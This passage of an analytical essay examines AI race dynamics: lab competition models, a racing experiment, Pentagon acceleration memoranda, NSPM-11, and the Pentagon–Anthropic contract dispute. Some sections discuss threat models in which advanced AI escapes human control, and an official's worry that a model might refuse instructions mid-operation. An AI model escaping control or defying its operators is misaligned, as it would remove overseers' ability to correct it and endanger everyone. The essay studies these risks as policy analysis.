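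The split also depends on how dangerous full-speed development is. Gan repeats the calculation with a 25% probability of catastrophe instead of 75%. The contest then accounts for 69% of the gap if it comes first in the calculation and 20% if it comes second, an average of 44%. The hazard externality therefore becomes the larger cause.

### Which of the numbers are assumptions

The 18 months and the 75% in the racing case are inputs. Gan took them, and the figure of three companies, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs put half their computing power into capability research, and set the strength of the contest to produce that share. The model calculates what the labs would do under a common rule, but it doesn't predict that they will race.

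The claim that the contest drives the race depends partly on how dangerous labs think going fast is. If the danger were 75%, discounting and the hazard externality couldn't explain why a lab would go so fast, so Gan attributes everything they leave unexplained to the contest. Labs might instead go fast because they think the danger is much lower. In Gan's own checks, if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%, labs would put more than half their computing power into capability research even without a prize to compete for. Gan reports that surveys of AI researchers give median probabilities of 5% to 10%, although those estimates are not specific to a takeoff this fast.

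The fit also fails if the takeoff period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months, because no strength of contest then makes a 50% research share a stable choice. Such a short takeoff is plausible, since Gan cites forecasts for the same period with medians from 9 to 18 months. If the contest keeps its original strength, labs race as hard as the model allows when the takeoff lasts 9 or 12 months. With a 36-month takeoff, the main results barely change.

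A more basic assumption is that safety research progresses when labs give it more time. If it didn't, delay would only add months of exposure, and labs would not slow down whether they were racing or following a common rule. If safety researchers learn mainly from new, more capable models, delay should help less than Gan expects.

Gan also holds the safety share at 5% while the labs race. The model therefore shows how rivalry takes time away from safety research, and cannot show a company cutting its safety budget, which is the choice in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. Nor do labs earn anything in it from serving customers during the takeoff. (In further results, more labs usually mean more risk, and one lab that slows down alone achieves far less than a common rule.)

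### An experiment with 338 players

People may not behave as these models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Fernández Domingos and Han had people play the race for money. They recruited players online and paired them, and each player acted as a company developing a technology.

In every round, both players chose a safe or an unsafe move. A safe move took a player one step forward, while an unsafe one took them 1.5 steps and paid more in that round. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, while the payments for single rounds ranged from 0.6 to 2.4 units. But the winner, unlike the loser, then risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. This risk grew with the share of unsafe moves the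 winner had made, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

For players who never vary their moves, the two higher-risk versions resemble a stag hunt, in which each player does best by matching the other's choice. With a maximum risk of 60% and nine rounds, two safe players earn 59 units each, while two unsafe players can expect 27 each. If one is safe and the other unsafe, the safe player gets 5 and the unsafe player can expect about 49.

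The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 players from 172 pairs. (A few pairs contributed only one player.) From the second round on, players chose the unsafe move

- 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%,
- 56% of the time when it was 60%, and
- 56% of the time when it was 90%.

Players were almost equally safe at the 90% and 60% risk levels, with a difference of about 0.03 standard deviations, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted before collecting any data that players would be safer at 90%. Players with a greater taste for risk, as measured by their choice among six gambles, were no more likely to choose unsafe moves, which also went against the researchers' expectations. The only clear effect of the risk level came from the 10% group, which they added later. Those players were less safe than the other two groups by about a third of a standard deviation.

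The opponent's previous move mattered more. The odds that a player would choose an unsafe move were about 1.8 to 2.4 times as high after an opponent's unsafe move, depending on the analysis. Sensible players in a stag hunt would respond this way, and the same response would spread corner-cutting from one company to the next.

The evidence for the finding in the title, that falling behind makes people less safe, is weaker. When both players had just chosen safe moves, each further step behind raised the odds of an unsafe move by about a third. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out the player's first-round move (p = 0.113). When players had just made an unsafe move themselves, the estimated effect was reversed, with those ahead somewhat more likely to make another. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns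 only after their original predictions had failed, and they warn that the analysis cannot isolate the effect of one round's move on the next. In their planned statistical model, the effects of the opponent's last move and the player's position also fell just short of significance.

The experiment cannot show that competition makes people less safe, because every player had a competitor. Showing that would require a comparison group that played alone or for a smaller prize. The experiment also leaves out the hazard externality, since an unsafe winner harmed nobody else.

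These players are poor substitutes for companies in other ways. They could earn a bonus of at most £5, and they had no customers, regulators or reputations to protect. A company makes its decisions through many people, including some whose job is to object, and it may have much longer than nine rounds to learn whether it can trust its rival. Even so, players facing a 90% maximum risk made unsafe moves more than half the time, although anyone who won that way stood a good chance of losing everything. If people accept that much risk to themselves to win, a company may well accept risks that fall mostly on others.

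### What is known about real companies

Evidence about companies consists mostly of expert judgment and single cases. Bengio and colleagues write that firms investing heavily in reducing risk may fall behind those that put speed first, and that a firm that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to less cautious rivals. They say countries face the same trade-off, particularly when a government believes that others are not taking comparable precautions. They also class harm to third parties as a market failure. For instance, when someone uses an AI system to make sexual images of a person without consent, the harm falls on the victim rather than the developer. Bengio and colleagues do not measure how much a company's safety spending changes when a rival speeds up.

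Some of the evidence from Bengio and colleagues suggests that competition doesn't always reduce precautions. Twelve companies published or updated frameworks in 2025 for managing the risks of their most advanced models, and several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures. But a company gives up less by publishing a framework than by delaying a release, and Bengio and colleagues find little evidence so far on whether such measures work over the long term.

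*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites OpenAI's decision to disband its "superalignment" team as a case of safety losing out. It describes the team as the company's only one dedicated to the safety and control of future superhuman AI. The decision fits the theory that rivalry lowers spending on safety but doesn't prove it, since a company can break up a team for many reasons and move its members to similar work elsewhere. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, quotes a warning from the information company Wolters Kluwer, itself a supplier, that some vendors "may be tempted to cut corners" to stay competitive.

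The experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* rated competitive dynamics among the most severe risks from AI. The average rating was 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 5, level with dangerous AI capabilities and with AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks. The survey used the Delphi method. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of risk, each rating those within their own expertise. They answered anonymously, read each other's reasons and could then revise their answers.

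The experts estimate a 16.6% chance (95% confidence interval 12% to 21.6%) that competitive dynamics will lead to a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies carry on as they are. If they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, the estimate falls to 7%, one of the largest reductions in the study.

A catastrophe in this study can mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, so the 16.6% is not comparable with Gan's 75%. The experts may also have imagined quite different efforts when estimating the 7%, because the study deliberately kept the description short. Many of them will have read the same theoretical papers, so their agreement makes the mechanism more credible but is not an independent test of it.

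### Liability, regulation and customers

Competition does not have to lower safety. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists incentives, liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems among the factors that can change the outcome.

Liability makes a developer pay for harm to others, which reduces the hazard externality. In the example of the extra month of testing, a developer that expected to pay the full $200 billion would run the test even if the delay cost it $1 billion. Gan's results give a rough idea of how much perfect liability could reduce the risk. When each racing lab counts all the hazard it adds, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 33%. It remains well above the 5.8% under a common rule because the labs are still competing for the prize.

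Liability is far from perfect in practice. Bengio and colleagues note that it can be hard to trace a harm to a particular design choice, and that responsibility is spread across model developers, application builders, deployers, and users. A company also cannot pay for damage that exceeds everything it owns. One response is compulsory insurance. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that if the law required frontier developers to insure against catastrophic risks, insurers would insist on minimum precautions before anyone could make a claim. This would probably raise standards among the least careful companies, but only if insurers can judge the risk of a kind of accident for which they have little or no past data.

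Regulation can set minimum precautions. If every developer has to run the same month of tests, none loses customers to a rival by running them. But a rule that raises safety effort without limiting speed may lose part of its effect. In Gan's model, if every lab has to devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%, racing labs also raise their research share from 50% to 75%, since each month of delay now gives less protection. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%. More productive safety research has a similar effect, and faster racing cancels between 26% and 34% of the gain. In the model by Han and colleagues, rules can also be too strict, because below a certain level of risk everyone in the race would be better off going fast.

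Customers can reward safety even when no law requires it. A hospital or bank loses money when an AI system makes mistakes, so it has good reason to pay more for one that makes fewer. If the month of testing brings in $1.5 billion of business from such buyers, a developer will run it even if it loses $1 billion of other business, and competition will then push companies to test more.

Pressure from customers works best for faults that the buyer notices and suffers from. A bank will pay for a system that does not lose its records. It has much less reason to pay for tests of whether the system could help a stranger design a weapon, because the bank would bear hardly any of that harm. Some work serves both purposes, because a model that reliably follows its instructions is a better product and may also be easier to control. For work that only protects other people, the buyer has the same incentive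 problem as the developer, so demanding customers could still end up with AI that is very reliable in ordinary use and dangerous to everyone else.

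## The argument that a race justifies rapid deployment

A demanding customer can push AI developers to be more careful or to move faster, and in January 2026 the Pentagon pushed for speed. Pete Hegseth summarized the reason in a Department of War memorandum to senior officials on January 9, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He gave no estimate of either risk. His comparison could be right for one use of AI and badly wrong for another, depending on what the country would lose by moving slowly and what could go wrong if it hurried.

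### Hegseth's orders on speed

The Pentagon issued two related memoranda the same day, and Hegseth promoted the new agenda in a speech on January 12, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). The agenda was the Pentagon's third strategy for accelerating AI in four years, by Defense One's count in *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026), so slow adoption was a familiar complaint.

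Under the new strategy, the Chief Digital and AI Office, which coordinates the Pentagon's AI work, must arrange with suppliers to put new models to use within 30 days of their release. Hegseth made meeting this deadline a primary criterion for future model purchases. A company that wants two more months to adapt and test a model for military users may lose the contract to one that doesn't. The 30 days must include security checks, testing, connection to military networks and formal approval to operate the model.

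Hegseth also ordered the under secretary for research and engineering to set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board". The board can waive non-statutory requirements, which are rules the Pentagon made itself and Congress did not put into law. Hegseth's list of obstacles includes testing, evaluation and certification, as well as slow hiring and contracting. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is also non-statutory, and he did not exempt it. Lopez reports in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* that Hegseth said in his speech that such barriers now counted as "operational risks". This treats the delay from a test as a risk comparable to the fault the test might find.

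Abou-Elias and Hartung, in *The Pentagon's AI Surge is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*, object that the Pentagon now measures success by how fast it adopts technology, not by whether the technology works. They also find no detailed guidance on obeying the laws of war or leaving Congress time for oversight. The first charge is a little too strong, because Hegseth ordered measures of both usage and "mission impact" and said future funding would depend mainly on them. But such measures are better at showing that a tool is useful every day than that it will fail disastrously once a year.

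### What "imperfect alignment" may mean

Hegseth did not define "imperfect alignment". An AI researcher would take it to mean that a system sometimes pursues unintended goals, but a Pentagon official might read it as imperfect agreement among offices. The rest of the memorandum gives the official's reading some support. Hegseth used related words twice more, both times about policy, when he said that his strategy is "aligned with" the White House's AI Action Plan and that older guidance has to align with his new directives. The phrase appears in a paragraph about how quickly the Pentagon learns and updates its systems. Soon afterwards, he told officials to treat "equities", Washington's word for the interests that each office protects, as they would in wartime.

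On the bureaucratic reading, Hegseth was telling people not to wait until every office agrees, which is advice managers often give and need not involve unsafe AI. On the technical reading, he was telling the armed forces to use systems that may not do what their users intend. The phrase "risks of imperfect alignment" is much more natural in the technical sense, and by 2026 the people who sold AI to the Pentagon all used "alignment" that way.

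Hegseth's other statements don't settle the matter. The press release, the Department of War's *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*, quotes his under secretary Emil Michael as saying that "speed defines victory in the AI era", but doesn't mention alignment. In the speech, as Lopez reports, Hegseth defined responsible AI as truthful AI that the military uses securely and within the law. A system that pursues the wrong goal could still meet that definition.

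Whichever meaning he had in mind, a race justifies accepting less reliable AI only if

- leadership in AI matters greatly,
- rivals will not slow down,
- caution costs leadership, and
- that cost exceeds the added danger.

### Leadership matters greatly

Leopold Aschenbrenner made a bold version of this claim in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 series of essays. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote his claims that superintelligence will give "a decisive economic and military advantage" and that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". They also quote the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan, which called it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win the race.

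Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing but set out the case for it fairly. A country that used AGI to automate work and research could turn its economic lead into military superiority. An authoritarian winner might abolish free elections well beyond its own borders and make its rule permanent. People who are ill now also have a great deal to gain from getting well-aligned AI sooner, if it can cure diseases.

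The main objection is that a small lead may not bring this kind of power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine numbered levels of AI capability and think a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but not necessarily one only slightly behind. A rival can also steal a model. They put AI companies' cybersecurity at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, where keeping out a determined, well-funded state takes level 5.

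In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue that the United States faces a dilemma whether or not China can steal its research. If China can, a crash program to build superintelligence gains the United States little. If China can't, and believes that superintelligence would leave it defenseless, it has a reason to attack the program before it succeeds. They think a state could avoid both outcomes only if its rivals didn't understand the stakes, didn't know how far the program had progressed, or thought they might still win. In the last case, the race would be close and leave no time to spare for safety.

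Winning might also fail to protect the freedom the winner set out to defend. The few people in charge of an American superintelligence would have the same advantage over other Americans as over China, and Katzke and Futerman think this would make a coup far more likely to succeed. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to race on behalf of democracy, although a democratic winner would at least start with courts and elections.

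Hegseth's case requires only that an army with better AI would have an advantage in the next war, which is much easier to believe than a claim about superintelligence. But the military has a record of expecting too much from new technology. Abou-Elias and Hartung recall that after the Gulf War of 1991, the Pentagon and its contractors claimed that laser-guided weapons could destroy one target with one bomb. Government auditors found that each destroyed target had taken an average of 11 tons of guided bombs and 44 tons of unguided ones. The American-led coalition still won, so the figures are a reason to discount the claims made for the technology, but not to do without it.

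### Rivals will not slow down

Hegseth said in January that the United States had been running "a peacetime science fair" while its adversaries ran "a wartime arms race", as Asianet Newsable's *US to become AI-first warfighting force to ensure military lead* reported. In October 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and many others called for a ban on developing superintelligence. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, pointed out that Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, announced a plan shortly afterwards to work toward superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Roussel and colleagues cite the institute's conclusion that an American moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

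China isn't the only possible rival. Rendall and colleagues, who argue against racing, cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programs in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed concerns about safety. Very few of those programs could have afforded to train a leading model, but computing power gets cheaper every year.

Wu's announcement is good evidence about Alibaba but weaker evidence about the Chinese government. Rendall and colleagues say China does not yet seem to be racing to superintelligence, citing the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that "US-associated actors" created and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that the United States has raced consistently, since it has let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

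Paul Scharre, who studies AI and warfare, told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that AI takes up only about 1% of the Pentagon's budget. He sees militaries competing to adapt their organizations to AI, but he doesn't see an arms race in spending.

A government can also affect whether its rival races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that when a country starts racing, it persuades others that they have to race too and that mutual restraint is impossible. They decline to say what a country should do if it were certain that its opponent would race regardless, because they think nobody is ever in that position. But governments often have to act when they are 80% sure of something, and the fact that they are never certain doesn't settle how much doubt is enough to hold back.

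### Caution costs leadership

Militaries have often had a working technology for years before making much use of it. In *AI on the Frontline*, Kreps (2025) gives the examples of early laser-guided bombs in Vietnam and the US Navy's first attempts at networked battle management, which both spent years in limited trials or minor roles. She blames long testing, disputes between the armed services, and slow changes in military doctrine.

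The same delay does more harm with AI because models improve so quickly. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described the Pentagon in August as struggling to keep up with models whose powers multiply within months. If suppliers bring out a better model every three months and approval takes a year, soldiers always work with a model four generations old. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point argues that fast deployment matters more than invention because new ideas in AI spread across borders almost freely. The advantage therefore goes to whoever has the computing power, the talent and an organization that can put the ideas to use fastest.

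These are good arguments against needless delay, but they don't show that the Pentagon should test less. Testing is only one of the three causes Kreps lists. The Pentagon could settle disputes between the services and rewrite its doctrine faster without dropping any safety checks. It could also test faster by hiring more testers or starting before a model's public release.

Skipping the work might even slow adoption. *Want to win the AGI race?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that nobody will let developers deploy superhuman AI if they can say only that it will "probably not" go haywire, so the country that wants to beat China needs a better method of alignment. This assumes that someone will ask whether the system is safe and has the power to refuse it. Hegseth's orders weaken the officials who would do that, so the refusal may come later, from soldiers who stop trusting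 a system after it fails.

### The cost of losing exceeds the added danger

People who want to race usually admit that AI is dangerous. Aschenbrenner thought racing was the way to make it safer. Rendall and colleagues quote his claim that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because the leader can use part of its lead to work on alignment when the danger is greatest. Washington could then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength.

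Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe another defense, that haste adds less danger than it seems to. If safety researchers learn mainly from the most capable models, or can get those models to do some of the research, slowing AI development also slows alignment research.

They answer that if racing doubles the speed of development, each generation of AI is the newest for half as long, so researchers have half the time to learn from it before a stronger one replaces it. This holds even if researchers learn mostly from the latest models.

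Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also use a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. A developer has a safety range, meaning the most capable AI it could handle safely, and a capability frontier, meaning the most capable AI it has actually built. It is safe while the frontier stays inside the range. Much safety research consists of tests that show when the frontier is about to leave the range, and those tests help only a developer that can stop. Racing therefore leaves less time for the research and makes it less useful. Laws, treaties and public debate also take time, and better AI doesn't speed them up much.

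Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner's plan assumes that China will not go to war to stop the United States from winning the race, and that an American government would choose to spend its lead on safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration would. The plan also requires that the race be close enough to justify hurrying and that the lead be wide enough to spend some of it on safety. Both can be true at different times, but the leader would have to recognize when its lead was wide enough, while its rivals claimed, truthfully or not, to be close behind.

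People also disagree about how much alignment is enough. According to If Anyone Builds It's *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, partial alignment of a superintelligence would still probably end in catastrophe. That would make "imperfect alignment" terrible to accept in such a system, but not necessarily in an assistant that drafts memos, whose mistakes a person can find and correct.

### The test as an inequality

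The four premises come together in one comparison. Hurrying is worthwhile only if

(fall in the chance of losing) × (harm of losing) > (rise in the chance of catastrophe) × (harm of catastrophe)

Suppose that haste cuts a country's chance of losing the race from 40% to 30% but raises the chance of a catastrophe by 2 percentage points. The expected benefit of haste is then 0.10 times the harm of losing, and the added expected harm is 0.02 times the harm of a catastrophe. Haste makes sense only if losing is at least one fifth as bad as the catastrophe.

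Many people would say that losing the race is at least a fifth as bad as human extinction if it means living permanently under a foreign dictatorship, but hardly anyone would if it means buying AI from foreign companies. Advocates of speed can pass the test too easily by assuming the worst kind of defeat and the mildest kind of accident, and their critics can make it too hard to pass by assuming the opposite.

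The result also depends on what the rival does. Suppose that each side shifts the odds by 10 points in its own favor by hurrying, and that each adds 2 points to the chance of catastrophe:

| | Chance of losing with care | Chance of losing with haste | Added chance of catastrophe | How bad losing must be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The rival stays careful** | 40% | 30% | 2 points | One fifth as bad as catastrophe |
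| **The rival hurries in any case** | 50% | 40% | 2 points | One fifth as bad as catastrophe |
| **The rival hurries only in response** | 40% | 40% | 4 points | No harm is great enough |

If the rival speeds up equally, the gain vanishes, but the risk that the first country added remains, and in this example the rival doubles it. If the rival has an even chance of responding this way, haste lowers the chance of losing by an average of 5 percentage points and raises the chance of catastrophe by 3. Haste is then justified only if losing is at least three fifths as bad as the catastrophe. If the chance of a response is above two thirds, losing has to be worse than the catastrophe.

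The argument for haste therefore requires that a rival's speed not depend on one's own, which is not quite the same as the premise that "rivals will not slow down." The case is equally strong whether the rival always hurries or never does, as long as its speed is unaffected. A defense secretary who wants to justify haste should explain why China won't react to it, and it is odd to announce an arms race in a public speech while counting on China not to react.

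Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence. A government that considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control will build it, since 20% is more than 10%, even though doing so risks everyone's survival.

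The example leaves out the chance that a Chinese system would also escape control. If that chance were also 10%, holding back would leave a 2% chance of catastrophe and an 18% chance of Chinese dominance. Building would remove the 18 points of dominance and add 8 points of catastrophe, so it would be justified only if dominance were at least four ninths as bad as losing control. But the example also leaves out war and the loss of democracy at home. If these were as bad as the other outcomes and together added 10 points to the danger of building, building would lose the advantage it had in the original example. Katzke and Futerman count these dangers too, which leads them to see the race as a stag hunt.

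Nobody knows the real probabilities, and in most of these examples a change of a few points reverses the answer. The inequality is more useful for showing what a person has to believe to accept the argument. It also shows why one rule for every use of AI is a mistake. Hegseth's strategy sets the same 30-day deadline for the chatbots the Pentagon is giving to three million military and civilian staff and for the AI agents it is developing for battle management, including "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to striking it. An error in a chatbot's summary usually wastes an hour of somebody's time, so even a small gain from getting it early is enough, but an error in choosing a target can kill people, so a month's head start has to be worth a great deal more.

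### Who may accept the risk

Even if the inequality favors rapid deployment, the risk also falls on people who had no part in the calculation. An American official who accepts a chance of global catastrophe also accepts it for people in Peru and Kenya, who cannot vote in American elections and may not care much which superpower leads in AI.

The physicist Arthur Compton faced a version of this problem when scientists wondered whether the first atomic test might set fire to the atmosphere. Katzke and Futerman quote his view that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. Compton helped lead the American bomb project, so he must have taken the prospect of losing to Germany seriously.

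Counting harms to everyone can give a very different result from counting only harms to one nation. Suppose that losing the race would harm only Americans, who are about 4% of the world's population, and that catastrophe would kill everybody. Even if defeat were as bad as death for every American, it would be only 4% as bad as the catastrophe, well below the one fifth needed in the first example. Someone who favors racing can answer that a Chinese victory would also harm Taiwan, Japan and Europe, and perhaps every later generation. Those harms may be enough to reach one fifth, but the argument then depends on what is good for the world, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call a more demanding case for racing than one from national self-interest.

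The objection that people haven't consented to the risks of rapid deployment can't mean that everyone has a veto. Governments impose risks on people who never agreed to them whenever they build a dam or keep nuclear weapons. Slow deployment also imposes risks on people who haven't agreed to them, such as soldiers who might have survived with better equipment. Requiring the whole world's consent would therefore rule out both rapid and slow deployment, because nobody will ever get it.

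It is more reasonable to demand that the public know roughly what risk officials are accepting, and that somebody accountable to the public be able to stop them. Racing makes both harder. Katzke and Futerman argue that a country racing to superintelligence would have to build it quickly, in secret and "without public input", which would undermine its claim to be acting for democracy. The Barrier Removal Board is a much smaller matter, but it can also drop a safeguard without a vote in Congress, because it deals only with the Pentagon's own rules.

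Surveys offer some evidence of what people would agree to. Roussel and colleagues cite a poll in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The October 2025 call for a ban set a similar condition and added "strong public buy-in". The poll covers only one country and has no bearing on immediate deployment decisions, such as whether to give Pentagon clerks a chatbot. Still, it is evidence against the claim that Americans would accept a few percentage points of extra catastrophe risk to be first.

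### Winning the race with safeguards

Many politicians don't accept that they have to choose between speed and safety. Katie Britt, a Republican senator from Alabama, says the United States must win the race and have safeguards while it does so. Some of the administration's policy has moved in this direction. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* quotes Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, as saying "the political winds have shifted" toward his side, mostly because AI is becoming more capable.

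In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on June 5, President Trump told the armed forces and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available "without delay". He also required AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and ordered testing and research to make sure they are.

Unlike Hegseth in January, Trump defined his terms. He defined steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behavior so that it pursues given objectives, which is close to what AI researchers mean by alignment, and controllability as the ability to monitor and correct what a system does. An inspector could at least ask whether a new model meets these definitions, whereas it is hard to know how much imperfect alignment would be too much.

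Critics doubt that the safeguards carry equal weight. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the order as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, says the order "pays lip service" to constitutional rights. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* points out that Trump also revoked restrictions from the Biden administration. He left the rules on autonomous weapons to an update that Hegseth had 90 days to write.

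The timetable partly supports the critics. Trump gave officials 120 days, until early October, to change their purchasing so that they could bring in new models quickly. They had the same deadline to submit standard methods for testing those models, and the methods then needed a review. An agency that met the purchasing deadline could therefore have bought models before it had an approved way to test them.

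Whether the middle position works depends on how much the safeguards reduce the benefit of haste. In the example where haste cuts the chance of losing by 10 percentage points and adds 2 points to the chance of catastrophe, suppose a safeguard lowers the first figure to 8 points and the second to 1. Haste is then justified if losing is more than one eighth as bad as catastrophe, instead of one fifth, so the safeguard strengthens the case for going fast. If the safeguard instead lowered the first figure to 2 points, losing would have to be more than half as bad as catastrophe, and there would be little reason to hurry.

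Safeguards that cause little delay are therefore easy to support whatever one thinks about the race. The decision is difficult when a new model has been out for 30 days and its testers need another 60. Trump asked for both speed and testing, and did not say which should take priority when they conflict.

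## The argument that a race demands more than one supplier

A buyer in a hurry can install each new model from the supplier it already has. To want a second supplier it needs a further reason, and Pentagon officials have given three since January 2026:

- A supplier may fail or withdraw, and a second one that is ready to take over keeps the work going. This is redundancy.
- The best model keeps changing, and a buyer tied to one company will often be using something worse.
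- The present supplier forbids some uses of its model, and another may allow them.

The need for redundancy doesn't depend on a race. A hospital keeps a backup generator because patients may die in a power cut, and it would need one even if it had no competitors. An enemy can make an outage more dangerous by attacking during it, but an army whose targeting software runs on a single model needs a backup even without that threat.

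The wish to escape a supplier's limits doesn't depend on a race either. It comes from a dispute over who decides how an army uses what it buys, and a defense secretary could object to a contractor's veto even if the country had no rivals. The race matters here only if someone also argues that a rival will do what the supplier forbids and gain by it, for instance by fielding weapons that need no human decision.

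Of the reasons to have more than one supplier, keeping up with the best model is the one that gets its force from rivalry. An army with a worse model than its enemy's may lose battles, whereas a tax office with last year's best model only works a little more slowly than it could, and nobody exploits that. But this reason requires only a rival, not a race with a finishing line, and it is weak if the leading models are nearly equal.

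The reasons also lead to different purchases. A buyer who wants redundancy has to install and test a spare in the same systems as the original. One who wants to keep up has to buy from whichever company leads, even one they dislike. One who wants to avoid a supplier's restriction needs only one company with looser terms, and can drop the old supplier immediately.

### Four contracts and one usable model

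*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. In the order, issued on August 27, Judge Rita Lin ruled largely for Anthropic. The two sides agree on most of the facts she sets out.

Defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Officials gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 they awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

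The Pentagon engaged Google, OpenAI and xAI in the same month, so it nominally had four suppliers. But *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026) reports that Claude was the only model it had approved for classified settings until early 2026. Emil Michael, the under secretary who oversees the Pentagon's technology, later explained that he couldn't simply turn on a few other models because classified systems take a great deal of work to connect to (Washington Technology, *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single AI provider, official says*). A second contract therefore provides no backup until the second model is running on the same systems.

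Michael dates his alarm to January 2026. American forces captured Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro on January 3, and Anthropic later asked the software company Palantir whether the forces had used Claude in the raid. Palantir's Maven Smart System, a command and targeting platform, had Claude built into it. Ma reports that Michael imagined the software going down or refusing an instruction during the next such operation. He took the worry to Hegseth, and said it was a "whoa moment" for the Pentagon's leaders when they realized they depended on one provider and had no alternative.

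Suppliers do sometimes withdraw. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) recounts that Google was the Pentagon's main industrial partner on Project Maven, the program that led to the Maven Smart System, until it pulled out in 2018 after thousands of its employees protested. Palantir took over the contract. Michael's fear of losing a supplier at a bad moment was therefore reasonable even before the dispute with Anthropic.

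### Replaceable parts and "any lawful use"

Hegseth's memorandum of January 9 to the Department of War contained two orders about suppliers, alongside his orders on speed. In one, he told program managers to enforce "modular open system architectures", which means building a system from parts whose connections are documented well enough for another company to connect its product without help from the prime contractor, the firm that holds the main contract. Engineers could then replace one company's model with another's.

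He also told officials to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, or by July 8. Such a clause lets the military use a model for anything the law permits, even if the developer's usage policy forbids it.

Replaceable parts serve all three reasons for wanting more suppliers. The lawful-use clause serves only the wish to escape companies' limits, and it is less necessary when a program can switch models easily. The program can then send a task that one company forbids to another company's model and keep using the first for everything else. Even so, Hegseth wanted the clause in every contract.

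### What Anthropic refused

The Pentagon had begun asking Anthropic for such a clause in fall 2025, while the two discussed putting Claude on the internal portal GenAI.mil. Anthropic's policy for military users already allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It agreed to drop most of the remaining restrictions but kept two, which barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a person making the decision.

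Amodei gave a different kind of reason for each. He said Claude could not carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could do. Testers could check this claim about the product, and it might no longer hold for a better model. On surveillance, he argued that a promise to stay within the law protects Americans too little because AI makes possible things that lawmakers did not foresee, an objection that a better model would strengthen.

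Michael answered that nobody can leave the military's rules "in the hands of one private company," as Toh and Mullins quote him. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief for the government, defends the Pentagon similarly. Thayer (2026) writes in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company is free to decline the government's business, but that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses leaves commanders uncertain about a tool they depend on.

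This is a strong argument against letting a company approve operations one by one, but a weaker one against a limit that both sides write into the contract beforehand, because commanders can plan around it. If an engine maker refuses to sell an engine for a flight it thinks the engine won't survive, the air force has to find another engine, but it still commands its planes.

On February 24, 2026, Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that he had many other vendors who had never raised them. That remark is compatible with Michael's complaint that there was no alternative, since the other vendors' models weren't yet in the classified systems. Hegseth demanded that Anthropic accept all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on February 27. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk or perhaps invoke the Defense Production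 Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

Amodei refused publicly on February 26. He had already offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

### The supply-chain-risk designation

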